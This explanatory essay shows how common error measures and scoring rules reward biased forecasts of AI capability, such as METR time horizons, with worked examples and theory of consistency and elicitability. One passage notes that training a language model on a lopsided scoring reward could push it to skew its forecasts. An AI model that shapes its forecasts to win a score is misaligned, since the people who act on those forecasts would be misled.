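# How error measures can reward biased forecasts of AI capabilities and risks

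## What it means to score a forecast

An error measure is a formula that compares a forecast with the outcome and assigns a penalty, which is meant to be lower for better forecasts. Statisticians, businesses and forecasting contests use these measures to decide which forecasters and models to trust. Under several common measures, a forecaster who consistently errs in one direction can earn a lower average penalty than an unbiased one. Statisticians have long known this, but it now matters for AI because people forecast how capable AI systems will become and when they might become dangerous, and then grade each other's forecasts.

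The term "time horizon" comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Suppose Ana forecasts that next year's time horizon will be 20 hours, Ben forecasts 70, and it turns out to be 40. Ana missed by 20 hours and Ben by 30. If we divide each miss by the outcome, Ana's error is 50% and Ben's is 75%, so Ana wins. If we divide each miss by the forecast instead, Ana's error is 100% and Ben's is 43%, so Ben wins.

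Which forecaster scores best matters because people act on forecasts. A company that expects a dangerous capability in three years will start on safeguards later than one that expects it next year. If the score favours low forecasts of capability, the forecasters with the best records will tend to be those whose advice leads to late preparation. If it favours high forecasts, people spend money on precautions that aren't needed yet and take the next warning less seriously.

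Commentators disagree about whether AI forecasts have been too low or too high. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) argues that nearly everyone expected slower progress than occurred over the previous 18 months, especially superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that influential scenarios and trend lines are far too high. Naam calculates that estimates based on METR's measure at 80% success are 33 times the task length shown in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times that shown in Google's. The disagreement is partly about which outcome to measure. METR uses self-contained tasks with results a computer can check, while Naam looks at messier work inside two companies, so the same forecast could be too low for METR's tasks and too high for the companies'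 work.

### Five error measures

Write *x* for the forecast, *y* for the outcome and *m* for the size of the miss, ignoring its sign.

| Error measure | Formula | Ana (20 hours) | Ben (70 hours) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | *m*² | 20² = 400 | 30² = 900 | Ana |
| Absolute error | *m* | 20 | 30 | Ana |
| Percentage error | *m* ÷ *y* | 20 ÷ 40 = 50% | 30 ÷ 40 = 75% | Ana |
| Forecast-relative error | *m* ÷ *x* | 20 ÷ 20 = 100% | 30 ÷ 70 = 43% | Ben |
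| Log-ratio error | log of *x* ÷ *y*, ignoring its sign | 1 doubling | 0.81 doublings | Ben |

The last row uses base-2 logarithms, so it gives the error in doublings. Ana's forecast was one doubling too low. Some graders square the log-ratio before averaging. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) lists the first four measures and calls the fourth "relative error", a name other authors use for comparisons with a simple benchmark method.

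Squared error gives heavy weight to large misses, and its units are squared too (hours become hours squared). Percentage error has no units, so it is convenient for comparing a forecast of hours with a forecast of dollars. That probably explains some of its popularity. In three of the four business surveys that Gneiting summarised, between 44% and 52% of respondents used percentage error. Academics favoured squared error. Of 32 papers in the 2008 *International Journal of Forecasting* that reported average scores, 21 used squared error and 8 used percentage error.

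Percentage error limits the penalty for forecasting too low, while forecast-relative error limits the penalty for forecasting too high. If the outcome is 40 hours, a forecast of 4,000 hours has a percentage error of 9,900%, but any positive forecast below 40 hours has an error under 100%. Under forecast-relative error, the forecast of 4,000 hours has an error of 99%, and a forecast of one hour has an error of 3,900%. Log-ratio error has no upper limit in either direction and penalizes a forecast of half the outcome as much as a forecast of double the outcome.

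### From one question to many

On a single question, percentage error ranks forecasts in the same order as absolute error, because it divides every miss by the same number. It favours low forecasts only across several outcomes, but graders nearly always score several questions and average the penalties.

Suppose three forecasters with the same information answer two questions. One outcome will be 10 hours and the other 40, but nobody can tell beforehand which will be which. The first forecaster answers 10 both times, so her percentage errors are zero and 75%, an average of 37.5%. The second answers 40 both times, and his errors are 300% and zero, an average of 150%. Forecast-relative error, which divides by the forecast instead of the outcome, reverses these averages. The two forecasters tie under absolute error, at 15 hours, and under log-ratio error, at one doubling. The third forecaster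 answers 20 both times and averages 75% under both percentage error and forecast-relative error. That is worse than the low forecaster's average under percentage error and worse than the high forecaster's under forecast-relative error.

An average score over many questions is also weaker evidence if the questions share a source. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the public record on 62 AI systems and found that 52 of the 71 substantive quantitative results in it came from METR's time-horizon programme. Those results share tasks and methods, so their errors can be correlated. A forecaster who failed to anticipate one surprise in that programme may be scored as wrong on dozens of questions.

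### Predictive distributions and bias

A point forecast is a single number. If the forecaster has thought about the matter, it comes from a predictive distribution, which is the set of probabilities they give to all possible outcomes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes one such distribution, from Cotra's January 2026 forecast of the longest 50% time horizon that any AI system would have by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, meaning that she thought a higher and a lower outcome equally likely. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40, so she gave roughly a one-in-five chance to anything below 15 hours and the same to anything above 40.

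In hours, this distribution is lopsided, with 9 hours between the lower mark and the median and 16 between the median and the upper mark. In ratios it is almost even, a factor of 1.6 down and about 1.7 up. If the whole distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, its mean is about 28 hours, higher than the median because of the long upper tail. A person with exactly these beliefs could therefore answer "what do you expect?" with 24 (the median) or 28 (the mean), and could answer 40 if asked for a prudent planning figure. A question's target is the summary it asks for, such as the median or the mean.

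Bias is a tendency to miss a target in one direction, so whether a forecast is biased depends on the target. Someone who reports 24 hours from the distribution above is unbiased if the target is the median, but about 4 hours too low if it is the mean. Someone who accurately reports 90th percentiles will overshoot the outcome nine times in ten and still be unbiased relative to that target.

A single miss is weak evidence of bias. By March 2026, Cotra already thought her January forecast was much too conservative, because a model released in February had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. She guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal,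 2026) reported the result as roughly one working week for recent models. If a working week is 40 hours, that is near the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast. This is well above the median, but a well-calibrated forecaster should see outcomes at least that high about one time in five. Showing bias would take a run of such outcomes on questions that don't all depend on the same surprise.

People who ask for forecasts often don't specify which number they want, such as the mean or the median. Gneiting quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who point out that surveys ask for a "best prediction" without defining "best", so some people may report means, others medians and others some cautious percentile. Gneiting considers the common practice of asking for an unspecified number and then grading it with some formula meaningless. He proposes either announcing the formula beforehand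 or naming the target and grading with a formula that suits it. This is necessary because each error measure has its own best answer for a given predictive distribution.

### Ranking, fitting and rewarding

A grader may use a score to rank forecasters once the outcomes are known. If the forecasters never knew the scoring formula, it cannot have affected their forecasts, but it can still rank the wrong person first.

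A modeller may use the same formula to fit a model. The computer adjusts the model's settings to minimize the average penalty on past data, so any bias in the formula carries over into the settings and every later forecast. The choice of formula matters even for a simple growth curve. If one AI system has a horizon of 1 hour, a later one has a horizon of 12 hours, and the curve misses both by 10%, the squared error in hours is 144 times larger for the later system. The fit will therefore depend mostly on the newest data. Log-ratio error gives the two misses equal weight.

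Comparisons between forecasting methods can also mislead when a method is trained on one error measure and ranked by another. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022), a tutorial for people who come to forecasting from machine learning, criticises papers that rank methods by absolute error when only their own method was trained to minimise it. The rival methods were trained to minimise squared error, so the new method's win may have nothing to do with its quality.

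Finally, a score can determine a forecaster's prize money or reputation, or serve as the reward when developers train a language model on forecasting questions. A person who knows that average percentage error decides the prize has a reason to lower their uncertain forecasts, and training can push a language model to do the same without anyone intending it. A lopsided formula seems likely to do the most harm in these uses, since it can distort forecasts that would otherwise have been honest.

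### The quantities that AI forecasts concern

AI Digest's yearly survey gives a fair idea of what people forecast. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* introduces the 2026 edition, which covers benchmark scores, revenues, public opinion and uplift (how much access to an AI system improves people's performance). About half of the 2025 edition concerned benchmarks related to AI research, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The error measures behave differently on each kind of quantity.

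Benchmark scores are usually percentages of tasks solved, so they cannot exceed 100%. A forecast's percentage error also depends on whether the score counts successes or failures. If the forecast is 90% solved and the outcome is 95%, the percentage error is about 5%. Stated as failure rates, the same forecast is 10% and the outcome is 5%, so the percentage error is 100%. Analysts often address this by stretching the scale near its ends, for example by using the logarithm of the odds of success, but Costa cautions that a ceiling alone does not make any particular scale the right one.

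Log-ratio error is a natural choice for time horizons and revenues, which grow by multiples, but it assumes that equal multiples are equally big steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from about 2 minutes to 30. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but log-ratio error treats the two steps as equal.

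The outcome can be blurry too. For the model with the 12-hour horizon, METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A forecast of 20 hours would have been 67% too high against the central estimate and 70% too low against the top of the interval. The ruler itself can change as well. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks, Costa found that each doubling on the old set corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. Someone who correctly forecast an eightfold rise in the old units would face roughly a twelvefold rise in the new ones, and would look like an underestimator. (Costa's comparison rests on seven systems, so the correction is rough.)

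The percentage error of a forecast arrival date depends on the starting point for counting time. Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2026 predicts an event for the start of 2029, and it happens at the start of 2028. The one-year miss is an error of 0.05% if divided by 2028, which is absurd, and 50% if divided by the two years that people actually waited. The effect of favouring low numbers also depends on the question. It favours forecasts of fast progress when the question is "how long until?", because a low number means an early arrival, and forecasts of slow progress when the question is "how capable by December?". Forecasts of early dates can also be proved wrong sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect an AI in 2027 that a company would rather keep than its entire human research staff, assuming no deliberate slowdown. That forecast could be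 proved wrong by January 2028. A forecast of 2045 can't be proved wrong before 2045 ends unless the event happens earlier, so until the event happens, a tally can count only against forecasts whose dates have passed.

Some forecasts concern yes/no events, such as whether a model will reach a given level of risk. The European Commission has been discussing a related proposal with companies that signed its code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*, developers would have to estimate when their future systems may exceed the highest risk tier that any of their existing models has reached. A regulator can turn that estimate into a yes/no question by setting a deadline. The outcome is usually coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so percentage error is undefined for every "no" because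 it requires dividing by zero. Forecasts of yes/no events are normally probabilities, and graders score them with formulas made for probabilities, such as the Brier score and the log score.

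## Which number each error measure asks for

Suppose a forecaster thinks next year's time horizon is equally likely to be 2, 8 or 32 hours, but she can enter only one number in a contest. For any entry, she can calculate the penalty under each of the three outcomes and take the mean, which statisticians call the expected penalty. Her best entry is the one with the lowest expected penalty, and which number that is depends on the error measure.

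| Error measure | Enter 2 | Enter 8 | Enter 14 | Enter 32 | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 312 | 204 | 168 | 492 | 14 hours |
| Absolute error | 12 | 10 | 12 | 18 | 8 hours |
| Percentage error | 0.56 | 1.25 | 2.44 | 6.00 | 2 hours |
| Forecast-relative error | 6.00 | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 32 hours |
| Squared log-ratio error (in doublings) | 6.67 | 2.67 | 3.32 | 6.67 | 8 hours |

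Her beliefs are the same in every row. Under percentage error, an entry of 2 hours has an average error of 56% (zero, 75% or 94%, depending on the outcome). An entry of 8 hours, her median, averages 125% because it is 300% too high if the outcome is 2. Even an entry of zero, which is always 100% off, would have a lower average error than her median. Under forecast-relative error, an entry of a million hours would also have a lower average error than her median.

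### Where the best answers come from

For squared error, the expected penalty has two parts. One is the variance of the predictive distribution (the average squared distance of the outcomes from their mean), which is 168 here and is the same for every forecast. The other is the squared distance between the forecast and the mean. A forecast of *x* hours therefore has an expected penalty of 168 + (*x* − 14)², which is lowest at the mean, 14 hours.

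The forecast that minimizes expected absolute error is the median, 8 hours. Raising a forecast by one minute adds a minute to the error if the outcome is below the forecast and subtracts a minute if the outcome is above it. Raising the forecast therefore lowers the expected error as long as the outcome is more likely to be above it than below, which is true until the forecast reaches the median.

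Percentage error divides each of those minutes by the outcome, so low outcomes count for more. A forecaster who moves up slightly from 2 hours loses in proportion to 1/2 if the outcome is 2, and gains in proportion to 1/8 if it is 8 or 1/32 if it is 32. The two possible gains add up to less than a third of the possible loss, so she should stay at 2. Gneiting describes the general answer as a reweighted median, found by multiplying each outcome's probability by 1/*y*, rescaling the results so that they add up to 1, and taking the median. Here the three equal probabilities become 76%, 19% and 5%, so the new median is 2 hours, which has more than half the weight.

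Forecast-relative error divides by the forecast *x*, so the divisor changes with the forecast. The penalty is 1 − *y*/*x* when the outcome *y* is below the forecast and *y*/*x* − 1 when it is above. As the forecast rises slightly, the penalty increases at a rate of *y*/*x*² for outcomes below it and decreases at the same rate for outcomes above it. Because *x*² is the same for every outcome, each outcome is weighted in proportion to *y*. The best forecast is therefore the median after multiplying each probability by *y*. This changes the three equal probabilities to 5%, 19% and 76%, so the median is 32 hours.

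Squared log-ratio error is squared error on a logarithmic scale, so the best answer is the geometric mean of the outcomes, the number whose logarithm equals the average of their logarithms. For outcomes of 2, 8 and 32 hours, the base-2 logarithms are 1, 3 and 5, which average 3, so the best answer is 2³, or 8 hours. If the grader takes the absolute value of the log-ratio instead of squaring it, the best answer is the median, which is also 8 hours here. For outcomes of 2, 8 and 128 hours, the median is still 8 hours but the geometric mean is 12.7, so contest organizers who promise to grade "log error" should specify whether they square it.

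Squaring the other two ratios doesn't remove their bias. Gneiting gives formulas for the best forecasts under squared percentage error (a result first published by Park and Stefanski in 1998) and squared forecast-relative error. For the three outcomes above, these forecasts are about 2.5 hours and 26 hours, respectively.

### How the gap grows with uncertainty

Few people think only three outcomes are possible. For quantities that grow by multiples, a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, is a more natural way to represent someone's beliefs. Its log-spread, *s*, is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the outcome. If *s* is the natural logarithm of 2, the forecaster is uncertain by a factor of 2, meaning she sees about a two-in-three chance that the outcome will be between half and double her median.

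The best answer under percentage error is then the median times exp(−*s*²), and under forecast-relative error it is the median times exp(*s*²). Both follow from the reweighting. If *z* is the logarithm of *y*, multiplying the probabilities by 1/*y* multiplies the bell curve by exp(−*z*), which gives another bell curve of the same width with its centre lower by *s*². Multiplying by *y* raises the centre by the same amount. The mean is the median times exp(*s*²/2), which is halfway between the median and the best answer under forecast-relative error on the logarithmic scale.

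| Uncertainty | Best under percentage error | Mean | Best under forecast-relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.1 | 0.99 × median | 1.00 × median | 1.01 × median |
| Factor of 1.5 | 0.85 × median | 1.09 × median | 1.18 × median |
| Factor of 2 | 0.62 × median | 1.27 × median | 1.62 × median |
| Factor of 4 | 0.15 × median | 2.61 × median | 6.8 × median |

Because the formula contains the square of *s*, the bias is negligible for things people can predict within 10% and very large for things they can barely predict. If a forecaster is uncertain by a factor of 4 and gives the best answer under percentage error, she should expect the outcome to exceed her forecast 92% of the time. Cotra's January 2026 forecast had a median of 24 hours and was uncertain by a factor of about 1.8, so the best answer would have been about 17 hours under percentage error and about 34 hours under forecast-relative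 error.

Forecasts usually become more uncertain further into the future, so percentage error can also change the shape of a forecast trend. Suppose the time horizon is 10 hours today and a forecaster's median forecast is that it will quadruple every year, to 40 hours and then 160. She is uncertain by a factor of 2 about the first year and by a factor of 4 about the second. To minimize her expected percentage error, she should forecast 25 hours for the first year and 23 for the second. Anyone who reads these as her central estimates will think she expects progress to stop.

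For a lognormal distribution, the best answer under percentage error is the mode, the peak of the curve when plotted in ordinary units, so someone could defend the low answer as the most likely value. That match is particular to the lognormal. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) works through a gamma distribution, another lopsided shape, with a mean of 2, a median of about 1.68 and a peak at 1. The best answer under percentage error is 0.69. In extreme cases there is no best answer. The asset prices that Gneiting simulated, for instance, fall so close to zero so often that a lower positive forecast always has a lower expected percentage error.

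How much this matters in practice is open to dispute. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* describes a large empirical comparison of forecasting methods and finds only small discrepancies between commonly used measures. The lognormal formula suggests this may be because measures nearly agree when uncertainty is small. A study of rankings also can't show much disagreement between measures if all the methods estimate roughly the same summary of their data. Neither condition is safe to assume for AI forecasts, where uncertainty by a factor of 2 or more is common and different people may report different summaries.

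### Consistency and elicitability

A grader who knows what she wants to learn can choose a target first and then look for error measures that suit it. An error measure is consistent for a target if reporting the target gives the lowest expected penalty under every predictive distribution the forecaster might have. In symbols, let *S*(*x*, *y*) be the penalty for forecast *x* when the outcome is *y*, and let *t* be the target's value. Consistency requires that E[*S*(*t*, *Y*)] ≤ E[*S*(*x*, *Y*)] for every forecast *x*, where *Y* is the uncertain outcome. The meteorologists Murphy and Daan introduced the term "consistent" in 1985.

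Absolute error and squared log-ratio error have the same best forecast when the outcomes are 2, 8 and 32 hours, but different ones when 32 is replaced by 128. Absolute error is therefore not consistent for the geometric mean, because consistency requires the geometric mean to be the best forecast for every distribution of outcomes.

Consistency alone is also a weak requirement. A measure that gives every forecast a penalty of 5 is consistent for any target, because no report gets a lower penalty than the truth. A measure is strictly consistent if the target is the only best answer, and a target is elicitable if at least one strictly consistent measure exists for it. The idea of elicitability goes back to Kent Osband's 1985 doctoral thesis on incentives for better cost forecasts. Lambert, Pennock and Shoham named it in *Eliciting properties of probability distributions* (2008).

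The mean is elicitable, and Leonard Savage described all the suitable measures in 1971. Draw any curve φ that bends upward everywhere, like the side view of a bowl, and draw the straight line that touches it at the forecast *x*. The penalty is the height of the curve above that line at the outcome *y*:

*S*(*x*, *y*) = φ(*y*) − φ(*x*) − φ′(*x*)(*y* − *x*)

Statisticians call these formulas Bregman functions. Under some technical conditions, they are the only measures consistent for the mean. If the mean is *m*, forecasting *x* instead raises the expected penalty by φ(*m*) − φ(*x*) − φ′(*x*)(*m* − *x*). This is the height at *m* of the curve φ above its tangent at *x*. It can't be negative, so no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the mean.

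Choosing φ(*y*) = *y*² gives squared error. Savage showed that squared error is the only Bregman function, apart from multiples of it, that depends only on the size of the miss. Choosing φ(*y*) = −log *y* gives *y*/*x* − log(*y*/*x*) − 1, which economists call QLIKE and use for forecasts of market volatility. Like percentage error, it has no units. In the running example, the mean of 14 hours has an expected penalty of 0.56, lower than the 0.75 for a forecast of 8 hours or the 0.82 for 32. QLIKE penalizes a forecast of half the outcome more than a forecast of double the outcome (0.31 against 0.19). The best forecast is still exactly the mean, so unequal treatment of high and low misses does not by itself make a measure biased relative to its target.

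Quantiles are elicitable too. A quantile is the value that the outcome has a given probability of falling below, such as 50% for the median or 90% for the 90th percentile. The standard measure is quantile loss. For the 90th percentile, the loss is 0.9 for each hour the forecast is below the outcome and 0.1 for each hour it is above. In the running example, the expected loss is 1.8 for a forecast of 32 hours and 7.4 for a forecast of 8 hours. A grader can also apply the same increasing function, such as the logarithm, to the forecast and the outcome before computing the loss. Work by Thomson and by Saerens shows that all measures consistent for a quantile have this form, again under technical conditions.

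For the median, the penalties for forecasting too high and too low are equal, so absolute error and unsquared log-ratio error are both consistent for it. A grader who wants medians can choose between them on other grounds, such as that the questions with the largest numbers can dominate the average under absolute error but not under log-ratio error.

Absolute error can favor an impractical forecast even when it is working correctly. R-bloggers' *Are you sure you're precise?* (2019) gives the example of a product that sells only occasionally, for which a forecast of zero will be among the most accurate by absolute error. If the product sells on fewer than half of all days, zero is the median. A shopkeeper who stocks to that forecast will never have any to sell, because the median is the wrong target for this decision.

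Percentage error is also consistent, but for a target that people don't normally want to know. Gneiting writes that this target "tends to support severe underforecasts" compared with the mean or median. He derives the target from a more general theorem. If a grader multiplies a consistent measure by a weight that depends on the outcome, the result is consistent for the same target computed from a reweighted distribution. Percentage error is absolute error weighted by 1/*y*.

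The theorem also covers informal weighting. Suppose a grader uses absolute error but, to emphasize surprising jumps, counts any question three times if the outcome exceeds 20 hours. In the running example, the outcome of 32 hours then has three-fifths of the weight, and the best answer rises from 8 hours to 32. Weights that the grader fixes before the outcome is known don't change the best answer, because they multiply every possible penalty on a question by the same number. For example, dividing each miss by last year's figure instead of this year's outcome removes the units and leaves the median as the best answer.

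### Targets that no error measure can elicit

Some reasonable targets have no strictly consistent measure. The usual way to show this is to mix two distributions. Suppose a target has a strictly consistent measure and has the same value *t* under two predictive distributions. Then *t* is the best forecast under each. If a fair coin decides which distribution the outcome comes from, the expected penalty of any forecast is the average of its expected penalties under the two distributions, so *t* is still the best forecast. An elicitable target, meaning one with a strictly consistent measure, must therefore keep its value when two distributions that share that value are mixed.

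The variance fails this test. If the time horizon is certain to be 8 hours, its variance is zero, and the same is true if it is certain to be 32 hours. If it depends on a fair coin flip between 8 and 32 hours, the mean is 20 hours, both outcomes are 12 hours from the mean, and the variance is 144. No error measure is strictly consistent for the variance, because a measure that made zero the best answer in the first two cases would also make it the best answer in the third, where the variance is 144.

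The same two distributions also rule out an error measure for the width of an 80% range, from the 10th percentile to the 90th, because that width goes from zero to 24 hours. A contest therefore can't properly reward people for reporting only how uncertain they are.

A grader can elicit the variance by asking for more than one number. The variance equals the mean of the squared outcomes minus the square of the mean, and both means are elicitable. In the running example, the mean of the squared outcomes is 364 and the mean is 14, so the variance is 364 − 14² = 168, as given earlier. In *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, Frongillo and Kash (2015) propose asking how many numbers a target requires, not only whether it is elicitable. They prove that the variance requires two, under technical conditions that rule out packing several numbers into one. For the 80% range, a grader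 can ask for the two endpoints and apply quantile loss to each.

A target can pass the mixing test and still not be elicitable. *Elicitation and Identification of Properties* (Steinwart, Pasin and colleagues, 2014) gives a general description of the elicitable targets. For targets that vary continuously with the distribution, the test determines whether they are elicitable. The mode passes the test, but Heinrich proved in 2013 that it is not elicitable. This means that no error measure makes the true most likely value the only best answer in general, even though that value may be the most natural thing to ask a forecaster for.

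Grading by hits and misses can reward entries that the forecaster considers impossible, even though it looks like a way to elicit the most likely value. Gneiting cites medical statisticians who suggested treating a prediction of survival time as correct if it is within a factor of 2 of the truth. Under this rule, an entry of 8 hours in the running example has a one-in-three chance of success. The best entries are 4 and 16 hours, both of which the forecaster considers impossible. Each has a two-in-three chance, because 4 succeeds if the outcome is 2 or 8, and 16 succeeds if it is 8 or 32.

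#### The average of the worst cases

People who manage risks often want to know how bad the worst cases would be on average. Financial analysts call this conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) or expected shortfall. For a yearly loss, the 90% CVaR is the average loss in the worst 10% of cases. It is more informative than the 90th percentile, which marks where those cases begin but would be the same whether the losses beyond it were slightly larger or a thousand times larger.

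Gneiting proved that CVaR is not elicitable, using a pair of distributions like the following (losses in millions of dollars).

| | Possible losses | Average of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | 0 (90%), 10 (5%), 50 (5%) | 30 |
| Company B | 20 (90%), 30 (10%) | 30 |
| A coin picks the company | 0 (45%), 10 (2.5%), 20 (45%), 30 (5%), 50 (2.5%) | 32.5 |

An elicitable target would have stayed at 30. The average changes because mixing the two companies changes which losses count among the worst 10%. Company A's loss of 10 is among its own worst cases, but in the mixture a loss of 20 from Company B takes its place.

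Adding a second number therefore helps. Fissler and Ziegel (2015) proved in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* that CVaR is elicitable together with the quantile that marks the boundary. Frongillo and Kash, who had conjectured that such combinations were generally impossible, later extended the result to a much larger family of targets.

In a joint score, the forecaster reports a boundary *q* and a worst-case average *r*. Once the loss *y* is known, the grader computes *L*, which is *q* plus ten times the amount by which *y* exceeds *q* (or just *q* if it does not). The expected value of *L* is lowest when *q* is the true 90th percentile, where it equals the true worst-case average. For positive losses, the grader can then use the penalty log *r* + *L*/*r*, which fits the general formula that Frongillo and Kash give. For any *r*, a lower expected *L* means a lower expected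 penalty, so the forecaster does best by reporting the true 90th percentile as *q*. The best *r* is then the expected *L*, which is the true worst-case average.

The theorem requires the boundary to be unique, which it normally is for smooth distributions. A more practical limitation is that joint elicitability allows comparisons only between estimates that include both numbers, as *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) points out. If two analysts publish worst-case averages without saying where their worst cases begin, no score of this kind can rank their estimates.

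### Announcing the measure or naming the target

Gneiting's remedy is either to announce the error measure beforehand or to name the target and grade forecasts with a measure consistent for it. The second option works only if the target is elicitable.

Disclosing the measure makes a contest fair, but it doesn't make the forecasts useful to anyone else. If the organiser announces percentage error, the forecaster in the running example can honestly enter 2 hours, but a company that takes her entry as a central estimate will prepare for a quarter of her median. Disclosure also relies on forecasters to work out which number the measure rewards, and those who just give their median will lose to those who do. Naming the target avoids both problems and seems the better choice whenever people will act on the forecasts.

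Neither remedy allows one forecast to be the best on several measures with different targets. Gneiting's example is the US Census Bureau, which planned to check its population estimates against the 2010 census with five measures, including root mean squared error (the square root of average squared error) and average percentage error. Its staff could not minimize both with the same estimates. Kolassa raised the same issue in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020), a commentary on M4, a large competition between forecasting methods. Gneiting recommends letting contestants submit a separate forecast for each target.

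The target also affects whether forecasts for the parts add up to the forecast for the total. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* considers two unrelated quantities, each with the gamma distribution described earlier. Suppose they are the revenues of two AI companies, each with a mean of $2 billion. The means add up to $4 billion, the mean of the total. But the best forecasts under percentage error are $0.69 billion for each company and $2.67 billion for the total, almost twice the sum of the company forecasts. An analyst who forecasts each company and adds up the results would therefore predict a much smaller industry than one who forecasts the total directly, even if both have the same beliefs and give the best answer under percentage error.

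Medians usually don't add up either, though the gap is smaller in this example (3.36 against 3.67). The preprint recommends squared error for forecasts that have to add up. Ideally, according to the preprint, forecasters would state a whole predictive distribution, so that readers could calculate whichever number their own decision requires.

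## Scoring probabilities: what proper rules guarantee and what they leave open

Forecasts stated as probabilities need a different kind of formula, called a scoring rule. The obvious one is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model will turn out to have a dangerous capability. If he says 30%, his penalty will be 0.7 with probability 30% and 0.3 with probability 70%, an average of 0.42. If he says 0%, his penalty will be 1 with probability 30% and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.30. He can therefore expect a better score from saying 0% than from reporting what he believes.

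This linear score is absolute error again, so the best answer is the median, which is 0 for an outcome with a 70% chance of being 0. A forecaster therefore minimizes their expected penalty by saying 0% if they think the probability is below 50%, and 100% if they think it is above. The Brier score squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome. Expected squared error is lowest at the mean, which is the probability when the outcome is coded 1 or 0. Under this score, our forecaster expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 30% and 0.30 for saying 0%.

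| Expected penalty for someone who believes 30% | Say 0% | Say 10% | Say 30% | Say 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear score | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Brier score | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Log score | infinite | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy (chance of being on the wrong side) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Accuracy, in the last row, counts a forecast as right if it was on the correct side of 50%. Forecasts of 1% and 49% therefore get the same accuracy on every question, although the first implies that people can ignore the danger and the second that it is almost as likely as not.

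### What propriety guarantees

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't lower their expected penalty by stating anything other than their true probabilities. It is strictly proper if every other statement raises the expected penalty. Let *S*(*r*, *y*) be the penalty for stating *r* when the outcome is *y*, and let *q* be the forecaster's true probability. A proper rule satisfies E[*S*(*q*, *Y*)] ≤ E[*S*(*r*, *Y*)] for every *r*, with the expectation computed from *q*. The linear score is improper. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because stating *q* always minimizes the expected penalty, but many other statements give the same expected penalty.

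For the Brier score, (*r* − *y*)², the proof takes one line. The penalty is (1 − *r*)² if the event happens and *r*² if it doesn't, so the expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)²

The forecaster can't change the first part of the expected Brier score, which depends only on how uncertain the event is. The second part is the squared distance between the probability the forecaster states and the one they believe, so it is zero only when they report honestly. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, note that the same algebra holds if *q* is the event's true probability. The expected score therefore also measures how far a forecast is from the true probability.

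Under a squared-error score, small departures from honesty add little to the expected penalty, because the increase is the square of the gap between the stated and believed probabilities. Someone who believes 30% and says 35% raises her expected penalty by only 0.0025, and a modest outside reward for sounding worried could outweigh that.

The log score is −log *r* if the event happens and −log(1 − *r*) if it doesn't. It is strictly proper too but has no upper limit, so a forecaster who says 0% gets an infinite penalty if the event happens. Statisticians disagree about whether this is a virtue. Supporters argue that it makes forecasters think carefully about every possibility, while opponents object that forecasters end up choosing arbitrary tiny probabilities just to avoid an infinite penalty (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025, *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in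 Probabilistic Forecasting*).

Both scores are related to accuracy, which uses a cut-off of 50%. A grader could use any other cut-off *c* instead, giving a penalty of 1 − *c* when an event happens that the forecaster put below *c*, and a penalty of *c* when an event the forecaster put above *c* does not happen. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the software package scoringrules, explains Mark Schervish's result that every proper rule for yes/no events is a weighted mixture of such cut-off scores. The Brier score weights all cut-offs equally. The log score gives more weight to those near 0% and 100%, and its weight on a cut-off of 5% is about five times its weight on one of 50%, which matters to a company that would delay a release over a 5% risk.

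Because the weights differ, two strictly proper rules can rank the same forecasters in opposite orders. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of forecasts of 90% and 51% for an event with a true probability of 70%. The Brier score favours 51%, which is 19 percentage points from the true probability, over 90%, which is 20 points away. The spherical score favours 90%. It divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. Both rules would rank a forecast of 70% first.

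### Scoring a whole distribution

For a quantity such as a time horizon, the log score is −log *f*(*y*), where *f*(*y*) is the predictive density at the outcome *y*. The score depends only on the density at that point, so probability placed close to the outcome does not improve the score.

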